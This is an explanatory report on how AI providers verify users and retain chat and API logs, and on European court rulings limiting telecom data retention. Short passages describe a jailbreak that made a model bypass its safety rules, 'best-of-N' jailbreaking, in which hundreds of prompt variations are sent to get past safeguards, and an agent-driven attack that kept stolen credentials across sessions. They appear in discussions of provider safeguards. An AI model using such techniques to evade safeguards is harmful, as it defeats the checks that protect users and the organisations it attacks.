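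A phone number is often enough to identify a user in China because mobile operators there register SIM cards to named people. The AI company may never see an identity card, but the authorities can trace an account to its phone number and then to a name. An American user who sends Persona a passport gives up more data in a single check, but far more people are traceable in China, including those who use a chatbot only for recipes.

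The April 2023 draft of the rules for generative AI would have required providers to demand real identity information from users. The final Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, omit that clause and forbid providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keeping prompts that could identify a user. Since the older laws still apply, dropping the clause probably made little difference to most users.

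### Age checks in American states

An age check establishes whether a user is old enough, typically 13 or 18, and doesn't have to reveal the user's name. Software can estimate an age from a face, and some digital credentials prove an age without revealing anything else. But a company that checks ages by scanning passports also collects names. Anthropic's policy covers both kinds of check under one heading, "Verification Data".

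Software that estimates age from faces is least reliable for people near the age cutoff. In a NIST evaluation published in 2024, even the better software was wrong by about three years on average, so it can't dependably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would use behaviour and account details to predict which ChatGPT users were minors. Adults it mistakes for minors can confirm their age with a selfie through Persona.

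California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours that they are talking to software, and take steps to keep sexually explicit images away from them. The law doesn't require the operator to find out anyone's age. A second California law, AB 1043, partly addresses this from January 2027. Operating systems will ask for the user's age or birth date when someone sets up a device, and pass an age bracket to apps. Nobody has to show a document, so a child can still claim to be an adult.

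Laws about pornography require stricter checks. More than 20 states require websites with a large share of sexual material to verify that visitors are adults. In Texas the threshold is one third of the content, which an erotic chatbot service might well exceed but a general assistant would not. Texas accepts government identification but forbids the company doing the check to retain identifying information. A retention mandate would require the company to keep it, so a legislator who wants both age checks and logs has to decide whether identity documents such as passport scans are kept or deleted.

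### A sudden need to check nationality

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Knowing a user's name and age would not have helped the company comply. The order applied inside and outside the United States and, as DW reported, included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government was worried because Amazon researchers had found a prompt that got Fable 5 to bypass its safety rules, known as a jailbreak.

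Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Anthropic's identity checks would not be enough for this, because they accept driving licences, which usually don't show nationality. To comply with a similar order without cutting off Americans, a provider would have to demand proof of citizenship from everyone who used the model. If those checks had an error rate of 1 per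 cent, the first calculation above would apply here too.

### Bills in Congress

In September, Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development* that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills. The clearest user-verification clause is the age check in the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. The original bill would require chatbot providers to make every user open an account and to freeze existing accounts until their owners proved their age. Providers could accept government identification or another reliable commercial method, but not a typed-in birth date. They would also have to bar minors from AI companions.

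The bill is meant to protect children, but every adult user would have to pass the age check too. It would not require providers to collect names or record what adults ask, and it would limit the age data they collect and how long they keep it. Many providers would probably still scan identity documents, because that is an established way to meet the standard.

PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June 2026 bill that would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities. A company can test its own model for these without knowing who its customers are. A bipartisan bill from October 2026 against foreign distillation would have NIST develop guidance for AI companies, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). NIST might recommend identity checks,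 but companies do not normally have to follow its guidance.

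## What AI usage logs contain and how long they are kept

For their own purposes, model providers already record most of what users ask and keep it for between a few weeks and several years.

### Chats, API calls and agent tasks

Chatbot providers store conversations partly because users want to find them again. The record contains the user's messages, any uploaded files and the model's answers, along with the account and the time. OpenAI's developer documentation calls this kind of storage "application state", meaning data that a feature needs to work. The company also keeps "abuse monitoring logs" to enforce its rules. These may contain the same prompts and answers, plus the results from classifiers, programs that estimate whether a text breaks a rule.

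An API call, a request that another company's software sends to the model through a programming interface, produces a detailed usage record even if the provider deletes the text. Ansari found that for each request, Anthropic counts the tokens the model read, wrote, used for internal reasoning and reused from a temporary store called a cache. The provider also knows the account, the time and often the region that served the request. From these records, it could tell that an account sent 3,000 requests of almost identical length between midnight and four in the morning.

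An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using other software. Suppose an accountant asks one to follow up on her firm's unpaid invoices. It searches her mailbox, opens 200 emails, reads the attached contracts and drafts reminders. A full log would contain her one-sentence instruction, everything the agent read, every command it ran and every draft. Most of that text comes from the firm's customers, who never chose to use the agent and may not know it exists.

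OpenAI keeps the application state of its hosted agents until the customer deletes it. An agent may also send data to other companies' tools, and those companies have their own retention policies, so they may still hold copies after the customer deletes the data at OpenAI.

### Prompts and telephone records

Chatbot logs can contain private details that a stranger could only guess from telephone metadata. The metadata might show that a woman called a cancer clinic twice in a week and then talked to her sister for an hour. If she pasted the clinic's letter into a chatbot, the log would contain her diagnosis, her medicines and perhaps a question about how to tell her children.

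Phone records are more useful than AI chat logs for some kinds of investigation. They show who talks to whom and, through the masts a phone connects to, roughly where its owner goes. An ordinary chat log contains little of this, although an agent with access to someone's mailbox and calendar could collect much of it.

Prompts are also easy to misread. A question about arsenic may come from a crime novelist or from someone asking on a friend's behalf, whereas people rarely dispute that a call listed in a phone record took place.

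### How long the companies keep logs

A retention period can start when the provider receives a prompt or when the user deletes it. OpenAI, in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), and Anthropic, in *How long do you store my data?*, both promise to erase a consumer's chat within 30 days after the user deletes it. If the user never deletes the chat, the 30 days never start. For API customers, the 30 days normally start with the request, according to OpenAI's developer documentation and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* Anthropic's strongest models fall under a separate policy, *Covered Models*.

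| Service | Ordinary period | Longer periods | Zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | For legal or security reasons | Not available |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; for some features, until the customer deletes the data | For legal reasons or to prevent harm | With OpenAI's approval |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | 2 years for flagged chats and 7 for their classifier scores; 5 years for training data and feedback | Not available |
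| Claude API, most models | Up to 30 days | 2 years for flagged content and 7 for its classifier scores | By agreement |
| Claude API, Fable and Mythos models | At least 30 days | During a safety investigation or for legal reasons | Fable only, for eligible businesses and a limited time |

Ansari reports that Google keeps abuse-monitoring records for 90 days on its Vertex AI platform, and for 60 days with certain powerful models, including some of Anthropic's.

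A law requiring providers to store logs for six months would mainly affect API calls, temporary chats and conversations that users had deleted, which probably include many of the most private ones. It would change nothing for a ChatGPT user who never deletes anything.

Anthropic's longest retention periods depend on whether its classifiers flag a chat. If a classifier wrongly flags a novelist's poisoning scene, the company may keep the chat for two years and the classifier's score for seven, so nobody could check the score against the text for the last five years.

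The five-year period for training data applies only to users who let Anthropic train on their chats, and the company says it stores those chats in de-identified form. Free text is hard to de-identify thoroughly because, for example, a pasted employment contract can name the user, her employer and her manager.

### Zero data retention and the strongest models

Zero data retention has exceptions even for customers who qualify. OpenAI still keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so staff can review them. It can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for a specific model, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep the content that its classifiers flag, and staff may read it.

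In June 2026 Anthropic removed the option for its new Fable and Mythos models. Some attacks, like distillation, are hard to spot in a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards.

By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the conversations the company keeps under this policy. If its software flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access goes into a log they cannot alter.

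Many businesses still found this unacceptable. Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that banks, healthcare companies and law firms could not adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. In August, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep zero retention and look for patterns of misuse another way. Anthropic soon announced a similar system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, and gave eligible customers zero retention on its Fable models until the system was ready.

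Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that Anthropic's system entered public beta in November. The customer stores its prompts and outputs in its own cloud account and encrypts them with its own keys. Automated software scans a rolling window of these records for suspicious patterns across sessions and accounts. When it finds one, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses, and the customer's security staff investigate. The system might detect operations like one Pogorelec describes, an attack on about 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

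Under this arrangement the customer holds the log and the provider keeps no copy, so a court that wanted the text would have to ask the customer for it. Alerting the customer helps when, for example, someone has stolen a bank employee's password, since the bank wants to know, but it is no use if the customer is the attacker. In OpenAI's version, the company also receives the type and severity of a suspected problem, without the text, so it can decide whether to act against the account.

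### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's six-month log-retention duty applies only to high-risk AI systems and covers logs of events in the system's operation. The Act is often misread as requiring chatbots to store everyone's conversations for six months.

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products covered by Annex I of the Act, or if its purpose is listed in Annex III. That list includes software for sorting job applications, marking exams and assessing people's credit, but not general conversation. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models require documentation and, for the most powerful models, risk assessments and incident reports. They do not require a log of users' conversations either.

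The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. It covers events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and oversee its operation. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in camera footage with a police database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, who verified the result, and the input data that led to a match, but they need not include faces that matched nobody.

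Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the text on activeMind.legal. Article 26(6), which Mishcon de Reya reproduce, puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use such systems in their work. Other EU or national law can set a different period, and Article 19 mentions data-protection law in particular.

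If an employer ranks job applicants with AI, the log might show when the software ran, which version it used, what score each application received and whether a manager overrode the result. The employer would have to keep that log for six months, and so would the software's supplier if it controlled a copy. Neither article applies if the same manager asks ChatGPT to write a birthday message.

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in Annex I products, but an amending regulation postponed them, partly because the European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards. Annex III systems now have until 2 December 2027 and AI in Annex I products until 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

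China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to collect real names and keep network logs for at least six months. The term "network operators" is broad enough to include AI services. The law calls for recording network operations and security incidents but does not mention prompts. Because Chinese accounts can usually be traced to a real name, even a log without prompts can link a person to a service at a particular time. Under labelling rules from September 2025, an AI provider that fulfils a user's request for generated content without a visible label must also keep logs that include the recipient's details for at least six months. India's cybersecurity directions require system logs to be kept for 180 days.

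### The New York Times order

A copyright case produced the closest thing so far to compulsory retention of chatbot conversations. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. According to beSpacific's *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, the newspaper and other publishers later argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were likely to delete those chats, and that OpenAI's normal deletion policy would then destroy the evidence.

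On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The key paragraph, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, set no end date. The order applied even to data that a user had asked OpenAI to delete or that a privacy law required it to delete. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), Wang wanted to find out whether the deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement.

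The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, and API customers without zero data retention. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, as Wang confirmed at a hearing on 27 May, or the Edu version for universities. API customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve. Ordinary users therefore lost the ability to permanently delete a chat, while large organisations kept the privacy terms they had negotiated.

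OpenAI objected that the order was far too broad, rested on speculation about what the chats might contain, and forced the company to break its promise to delete data within 30 days. It asked Wang to reconsider and then appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein, who rejected the objections because OpenAI's user agreement already said the company might retain data as part of a legal process. Almost every online service has a similar clause, so his reasoning would apply well beyond OpenAI. Wang also rejected a challenge from a ChatGPT user who had compared the order to mass surveillance. She saw it as an instruction to one private company to keep data for the limited purposes of a lawsuit.

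Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the dispute by calling for an "AI privilege". Willison quotes Altman as saying that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor.

OpenAI put the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. It negotiated with the publishers over searching a small, anonymised sample on its own servers, using agreed keywords. According to beSpacific's account, this put the company in an awkward position, because helping the publishers search sooner might also end the retention sooner.

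The general duty ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang put into effect on 9 October. OpenAI still kept user data from April to September 2025, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The stored data presumably go back to April because chats that users deleted in mid-April were still awaiting erasure when the order arrived. OpenAI also had to keep preserving data from accounts that the Times had flagged, and the newspaper could flag more, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*.

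In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million de-identified chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI argued that nearly all of them were irrelevant to the case and offered to search them for relevant ones instead. Wang declined to reconsider in December, noting that the sample was a tiny fraction of the total, that OpenAI would remove identifying details and that a protective order limited who could see the chats. Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. He reasoned that users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose telephone calls the authorities secretly record.

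Those 20 million chats were part of OpenAI's ordinary records, so the publishers could have obtained them without the May 2025 order. Any log that a company keeps may become evidence in a lawsuit. If a government required AI providers to keep chat logs for six months to help the police, companies suing each other could ask for those logs too, unless the law prevented it.

### What it costs to keep everything

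OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day. Suppose each prompt and its answer take up 4 kilobytes, which is roughly 700 words of plain text. Then

$$2.5\times10^{9}\times 4\ \text{KB} = 10\ \text{TB a day},\qquad 10\ \text{TB}\times 180 = 1.8\ \text{PB}.$$

Storing 1.8 petabytes costs $36,000 a month, assuming a price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month. ChatGPT has probably grown since then, but even ten times as much text would cost only $360,000 a month.

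Agents could change this, depending on what the law requires. At each step, an agent's software typically sends the model the whole record of the task so far, plus whatever is new. If each of $n$ steps adds $s$ kilobytes, the finished record is $ns$ kilobytes long, but a log with a full copy of every request contains

$$s\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}\ \text{KB}.$$

A careless definition of "log" could raise storage costs a hundredfold. A task with 200 steps of 5 kilobytes each produces a finished record of 1 megabyte, but a log of every request is about 100 megabytes. At 25 million such tasks a day, storing 180 days of finished records would cost about $90,000 a month, and storing full copies of every request would cost about $9 million a month.

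Searching and protecting an archive of ordinary text is harder than storing it. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, 180 days of logs contain 450 billion prompts. If software searched them for signs of a crime and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would produce 4.5 million false alarms. Checking each one for two minutes would take 150,000 hours, which is a year of full-time work for more than 80 people.

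The provider would also have to protect the archive from thieves and curious employees, and erase each record from every backup when its retention period ended. Lawyers would have to deal with court orders and work out which country's law applied to each conversation, as OpenAI had to do for its European users. These costs do not shrink in proportion to company size. A start-up whose 10,000 users each send ten prompts a day would collect 72 gigabytes of text in 180 days, which fits on a memory stick, but it would still need someone who knew how to answer a court order.

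## How European courts limited telecom data retention

Since 2010, European courts have repeatedly struck down or narrowed laws that make telephone and internet companies store metadata on all their customers. Most of the rulings come from the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg, whose reading of EU law binds the courts of every member state. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, a separate court, hears complaints against the 46 countries of the Council of Europe.

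### The 2006 directive and the German ruling

The EU adopted the Data Retention Directive in 2006, after the bombings in Madrid and London. Operators had to record the source, destination, date, time, duration and type of each communication, the equipment involved and the location of mobile phones, according to Agence Europe's *Most Member States want new EU legislative framework*. The records did not include what callers said. Each country chose a retention period between six months and two years.

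Germany chose a retention period of six months. About 35,000 people challenged the law before the Federal Constitutional Court, which declared it void in March 2010 and ordered operators to delete the data they had stored. The judges thought that keeping six months of metadata on everyone could be compatible with the constitution under strict conditions, but that this law was too weak on data security, on what the authorities could use the records for and on telling people about that use. They reasoned that people who can't find out who is looking at their records may come to feel watched all the time.

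The judges also told the legislature to consider the combined effect of all such databases, because the state must not end up recording nearly everything citizens do. They were more lenient about internet addresses, and allowed the police to identify the user of an address without a judge's order.

### Digital Rights Ireland, 2014

An Irish campaign group, Digital Rights Ireland, challenged retention in the Irish courts, and more than 11,000 people brought a similar case in Austria. Both countries' courts asked the Court of Justice whether the directive was valid. In April 2014 the Court declared the directive invalid from the start.

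The Court used the proportionality test, which asks whether a measure that limits a right serves a legitimate aim, is suitable and necessary, and does no more harm than good. The judges held that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and accepted that stored metadata could help, but the directive failed because it went far beyond what was necessary. The Council of the EU's *Presidency Outcome Paper* (2025) summarises the judgment as finding that the directive covered all people, all means of electronic communication and all traffic data, with no exception or limit related to serious crime. It included people with no connection to any crime, and even people such as lawyers, whose communications are protected by professional secrecy.

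The Court also objected that the directive left each country to decide which officials could see the data and did not require a court to approve their requests. Many governments concluded that they could keep mass retention if they wrote better rules on access.

### Tele2 Sverige and Watson, 2016

The day after that judgment, the Swedish operator Tele2 told its regulator that it would stop storing the data. The regulator ordered it to resume, and Tele2 went to court. In Britain, the MP Tom Watson and others challenged a replacement law that Parliament had passed within days in July 2014. The Court of Justice decided the two cases together in December 2016.

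With the directive gone, these were purely national laws, but the Court could still review them because an older EU law, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, makes communications confidential and permits only necessary and proportionate exceptions. The Court held that a country may not require general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data to fight crime, however good its access rules are. A country may require targeted retention to fight serious crime if objective evidence connects the chosen people or places with such crime.

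The British and Swedish laws would have failed even with better access rules, because the Court treats storage and access as two separate interferences with privacy. Storing records of everyone's movements and contacts creates a risk even if no official ever opens them, because a thief could steal them or a later government could use them differently. Access intrudes more deeply on the few people whose records officials read. Each interference therefore needs its own justification, so strict access rules do not justify storing too much, and officials need separate grounds to read data that a company stores lawfully.

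The Court allowed access to traffic and location data only in cases of serious crime and with prior approval by a court or an independent authority. In 2021, it added in an Estonian case about petty thefts and bank-card fraud that a public prosecutor can't give this approval, because the prosecutor is a party to the case.

The Court requires less protection for data that reveal less. In a 2018 case, Spanish police investigating the robbery of a wallet and a phone wanted the names of anyone who had put a SIM card into the stolen phone over 12 days. The Court allowed this, although the robbery did not count as a serious crime, because the names would reveal very little about anyone's private life.

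### La Quadrature du Net, 2020

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, challenged French retention law, and Belgian organisations brought a parallel case. Governments told the Court that its 2016 ruling would leave them unable to deal with terrorism. In October 2020 the Court still barred governments from requiring general data retention to fight crime, but it made several exceptions.

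Under the largest exception, a government may order operators to keep everyone's traffic and location data if it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order must have a time limit, though the government can renew it, and a court or independent body must be able to check that the threat exists. Under a second exception, operators may keep the internet protocol (IP) addresses from which all users connect, for as long as is strictly necessary to fight serious crime. They may also keep everyone's identity data for investigating any crime.

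IP addresses got special treatment because they may be the only clue to a crime committed entirely online. Suppose someone uploads abuse images at 21:04. The website records an IP address, and the internet provider's records show which customer was using it at that moment. Home IP addresses often change, so once the provider deletes its records, nobody can link the address to that customer.

The Court also set conditions for using software to search the stored data of all users for suspicious patterns. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, by Mildebrath and González Vidal, lists them. A government may order such a search only for national security and for a limited time, and an effective review of the order must be available. The search criteria must be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and may not come from a self-learning system. A person must check each match.

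Some governments hoped to treat very serious crime as a threat to national security. An Irish jury convicted Graham Dwyer of murder in 2015 after prosecutors used stored phone records to trace his movements. He challenged the Irish retention law, and in 2022 the Court of Justice held that even murder does not count as a threat to national security. It also held that police investigating a murder may not use data that operators keep only for national security, because officials may use retained data only for its original purpose or a more important one. The ruling did not free Dwyer, because the Irish courts still allowed the evidence.

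### SpaceNet, 2022

Germany had passed a much milder retention law in 2015. It required operators to keep location data for four weeks and traffic data for ten weeks. It excluded emails, as well as calls to certain counselling lines. The internet provider SpaceNet and Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary sued, and the German regulator stopped enforcing the law before it took full effect.

In September 2022 the Court of Justice rejected this law too. Four weeks of location data still show where someone sleeps, works and worships, and which clinic they visit. A shorter period reduces the harm but does not make retention targeted, since the law still covers almost everyone. Mildebrath and González Vidal, citing a survey by EU prosecutors, report that some authorities still call their regimes targeted merely because they limit how long operators keep the data.

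### The French copyright case, 2024

A French authority long known as Hadopi pursues people who share copyrighted films and music. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of telecommunications Document Pool* explains how the system works. Rights holders collect the IP addresses of people sharing their files. The authority sends these to internet providers in automated requests and receives the customers' names and contact details. It sends two warnings and can take legal action after a third violation. Illegal downloading is not a serious crime, so under the 2020 ruling this use of retained IP addresses looked unlawful.

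In April 2024 the full Court allowed it, reasoning that storing IP addresses is not a serious interference if the provider keeps them in "watertight" separation from its other data. One database would show which customer had which address at what time. Nobody could combine it with a record of the websites the customer visited, so the authority would learn little more than the customer's name.

The authority didn't need a judge's approval for most requests, but the Court required independent review when repeated matches might reveal something private. For example, the titles of the shared files might suggest someone's political views.

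The rulings from 2014 to 2024 produce this ladder:

| Records | Whose | Least serious aim that is enough | Main conditions for keeping them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity data | Everyone's | Any crime | Clear legal rules |
| IP addresses in watertight separation | Everyone's | Any crime, under the 2024 ruling | Technical barriers against combining data; limited period |
| Other IP addresses | Everyone's | Serious crime | No longer than strictly necessary |
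| Traffic and location data | Selected people's, or those in selected places | Serious crime | Objective and non-discriminatory criteria; limited period |
| Traffic and location data | Everyone's | National security | Genuine threat; time limit; effective review |

Under these rules, police investigating an online insult can find out who holds an email account. Police investigating an armed robbery can also ask which phones were near the bank, but the operator will have that information only if the area was already under targeted retention or if it keeps the data for its own business. If the operator has it only because of a national-security order, the police may not use it.

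### Did the 2024 ruling relax the rules?

Before 2024, the Court treated general retention of IP addresses as a serious interference. Governments have a strong interest in whether that is still the normal rule, because few of them would do this much work only to catch people who pirate films.

Legal scholars disagree about whether the judgment changed doctrine, refined it, or only decided a case about one unusual French system. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, sees a change and reads the judgment as accepting general retention of IP addresses even for petty offences. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite M. Maurer and E. Tuchtfeld, who think the Court underestimated the intrusion and that legislators should not use the ruling as a blueprint, or should do so only with great care. M. Rojszczak doubts that keeping categories of retained data separate works as well as the judges assume,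 since authorities can combine the data they receive with information they already have. Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, thinks the Court weighed the interests correctly and that compulsory IP retention is lawful.

The judgment partly supports the broad reading, because the Court referred to criminal offences in general, not just copyright infringement. But its reasoning depends on the separation, so a country that stores addresses next to browsing records can't rely on it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, says the reasoning does not extend to traffic and location data.

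Advocate General Maciej Szpunar wants to extend it to those data. An Advocate General is an independent adviser who proposes a solution to the judges before they decide, and Szpunar also advised the Court in the copyright case. In his opinion of 3 September 2026 on a Belgian law, summarised in the CJEU press release *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he argues that a country could require general retention of traffic and location data if operators kept each category apart for the whole period, so that nobody could draw precise conclusions about a person's life.

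He would still find against Belgium, because its law doesn't require such separation and in some cases lets operators decide what to keep and for how long. The judges don't have to follow him and have not yet ruled.

Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*, object to Advocate General Szpunar's position because the Court has rejected general retention of traffic and location data for fighting crime in every case since 2014. They do take seriously his complaint that operators now have to maintain overlapping databases for national security, serious crime and ordinary crime, since each extra copy can be lost or misused. They would simplify this by removing the exceptions rather than permitting more retention, as Szpunar proposes.

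His proposal is harder to apply to location data. An IP address reveals fairly little once it is separated from browsing records, but a month of phone locations shows where the phone's owner lives and works even if the operator stores nothing else with it. Keeping categories of data apart would therefore not be enough. The operator would also have to break up each person's location history, and it isn't clear that the police would have much use for what was left.

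### The Strasbourg court

The European Court of Human Rights applies the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. It decided two retention cases in February 2024.

Slovenian courts convicted Milko Škoberne, a judge, of taking bribes, partly on the evidence of phone records that operators had to keep on all their customers for 14 months. The Strasbourg court found a violation because the law had made operators store everyone's data without limiting storage to what was necessary. Since the storage was unlawful, so were the authorities' access to the data and their use of it at his trial. This ruling went further than the Irish outcome, where the evidence was still accepted even though the retention law was struck down.

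The Strasbourg judges nonetheless had "no doubt" that tracing communications could be of considerable importance for law enforcement, though they admitted that "this point has not been demonstrated by any empirical data". The Court of Justice has not relied on statistics either. Both courts generally assume that retention helps and ask whether it goes too far.

*Podchasov v. Russia* concerned the content of messages. Russian law required messaging services to store metadata for a year and the messages themselves for up to six months, and to give the security service whatever it needed to decrypt them. In 2017 the service ordered Telegram to help it read the messages of six terrorism suspects. Telegram refused, saying it could not do this without weakening encryption for everyone. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user who was not one of the six, brought the case.

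The court unanimously found that the law violated his rights. The law covered every user, the security service could access the data without adequate safeguards against abuse, and decrypting a few people's messages would have made all users less secure. Russia had already left the Council of Europe, so the judgment was unlikely to change Russian practice, but the same convention still binds every EU country. In 2014 the Court of Justice had said that the EU directive left the core of the right to privacy intact because operators did not store content, whereas the Russian law required content to be stored.

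### France, Belgium and Denmark

Some countries gave up general retention after these rulings. Austria, Romania, Slovenia and the Netherlands have no general retention law for criminal investigations, and their police use data that companies keep for business purposes or preserve on request. Spain and Poland still require operators to keep subscriber, traffic and location data for 12 months. In Italy, operators in effect have to keep traffic data for six years because investigators may need it in terrorism and organised-crime cases. Italy's highest court of appeal has repeatedly called this proportionate because a judicial authority controls access.

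France relies on the national-security exception, and its prime minister has renewed the order for general retention every year since 2021. L. M. Landerer, whom Mildebrath and González Vidal quote, accuses France of "creatively exploiting" the exception and says that its public prosecutor has affirmed a continuous threat since 1994. France's highest administrative and criminal courts accept the arrangement. The wording of the 2020 ruling makes the exception easy to invoke, because some terrorist attack is always foreseeable in a large country.

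French police also appear to have a way around the rule that data retained for national security may be used only for that purpose. They can issue a preservation order for particular records that operators hold on national-security grounds, then read those records in a serious crime investigation. The French Senate's law committee described the legal position as uncertain in a 2023 report, and the procedure is hard to reconcile with the Irish ruling of 2022.

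After Belgium's constitutional court had annulled two data retention laws, parliament passed a third in 2022 that targets places by their crime rate. Operators must keep traffic and location data in any judicial district with at least three serious offences a year per 1,000 residents, and for longer where the rate is higher. The law also covers airports, railway stations and other sensitive sites. The crime threshold is low for a district that contains a city, and according to Berthélémy and Lund, the criteria cover almost the entire country. The constitutional court upheld most of the law in 2024 without referring the geographical criteria to the EU Court of Justice, so Szpunar's case concerns only the provisions on fraud and network security.

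Denmark, like France, has made general retention for national security practically permanent. It also targets people convicted of serious offences, and small areas where serious crime is well above the national average, for data retention. EDRi calls the Belgian and Danish laws "general and indiscriminate data retention in disguise".

The Danish and Belgian maps can be objective and still cover nearly everyone, since the Court never said how much of a country could be targeted. But in the 2016 ruling, the purpose of targeting was to distinguish people connected with serious crime from everyone else, and a criterion that selects almost the whole population doesn't do that.

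### Germany's three months

Germany has had no retention duty in force since 2010. The previous government wanted to rely on preservation orders, but the present one chose to require retention of IP addresses, the data for which the Court of Justice had allowed retention most broadly. The justice ministry published a draft in December 2025, and the cabinet adopted the bill on 22 April 2026, according to Gleiss Lutz's *German Government’s draft bill on IP address retention in criminal proceedings*.

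The bill would require internet access providers to keep records for three months of which customer had which IP address and certain port numbers. The port numbers are necessary because mobile operators often give one address to many customers at once. The bill would also introduce preservation orders for traffic and location data and repeal Germany's old duty to store such data on everyone. D64, a digital-policy association, welcomes the repeal but opposes the new duty to store IP addresses in its parliamentary lobbying register entry, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026).

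Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026), the text of the bill, gives fake online shops as an example. A buyer may wait weeks for a parcel before realising the shop never existed, and by then the provider may have deleted the record that would identify the seller. The Bundesrat (2026), the chamber that represents the German states, welcomed the bill in June as a major contribution to internal security.

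Most of the argument is about how long providers should keep data. *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026), a statement by the Piratenpartei, a small party that opposes all such retention, cites a Federal Criminal Police Office analysis of about 66,000 suspected cases involving images of child abuse. If providers had kept IP addresses for 14 days, the police could have traced about 85 per cent of these cases to a connection, and about 90 per cent if providers had kept them for 26 days.

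So the 12 extra days would have helped with some 3,300 cases. Retention beyond day 26 could have helped with at most 6,600 more, and probably fewer, since some cases may be untraceable for other reasons. That is a good argument for retaining data for a month, but a much weaker one for three months. The police and the government reasonably reply that the figures don't necessarily apply to other crimes, because victims of a fake shop report it later than an automated system reports an illegal image. But the government has given no comparable figures for fraud. It bases the three months on police experience, and it has rejected both an expiry date for the law and a separate evaluation, the obvious ways to find out whether three months is the right period.

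Bundestag's *Sachverständige uneins bei geplanter IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026) reports that experts disagreed sharply at a parliamentary hearing on 7 October. Niko Härting of the German Bar Association said the three-month retention period was arbitrary. He also criticised the access rules, which would let police identify someone on an initial suspicion of any crime, even an insult, without a judge's order. Intelligence agencies could also make requests. Christoph Brill of the German Journalists' Association feared that this would discourage investigative reporting. The government says the level of protection stays the same, and the 2010 German judgment and the 2024 copyright ruling both support some access without a judge's order. On 16 November the bill was still before the Bundestag.

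### The EU law that has not arrived

The European Commission has spent several years preparing a replacement for the 2006 directive. An expert group it set up in 2023 recommended common rules. The Commission then promised an impact assessment by early 2026 and a possible proposal by the end of June. In July 2026, *Towards new EU data retention rules*, by González Vidal and Mildebrath, reported that the Commission had published neither, and that the prospects for new rules had become less certain because at least one influential country had reservations. On 20 November, Berthélémy and Lund were still writing about the Commission's plans.

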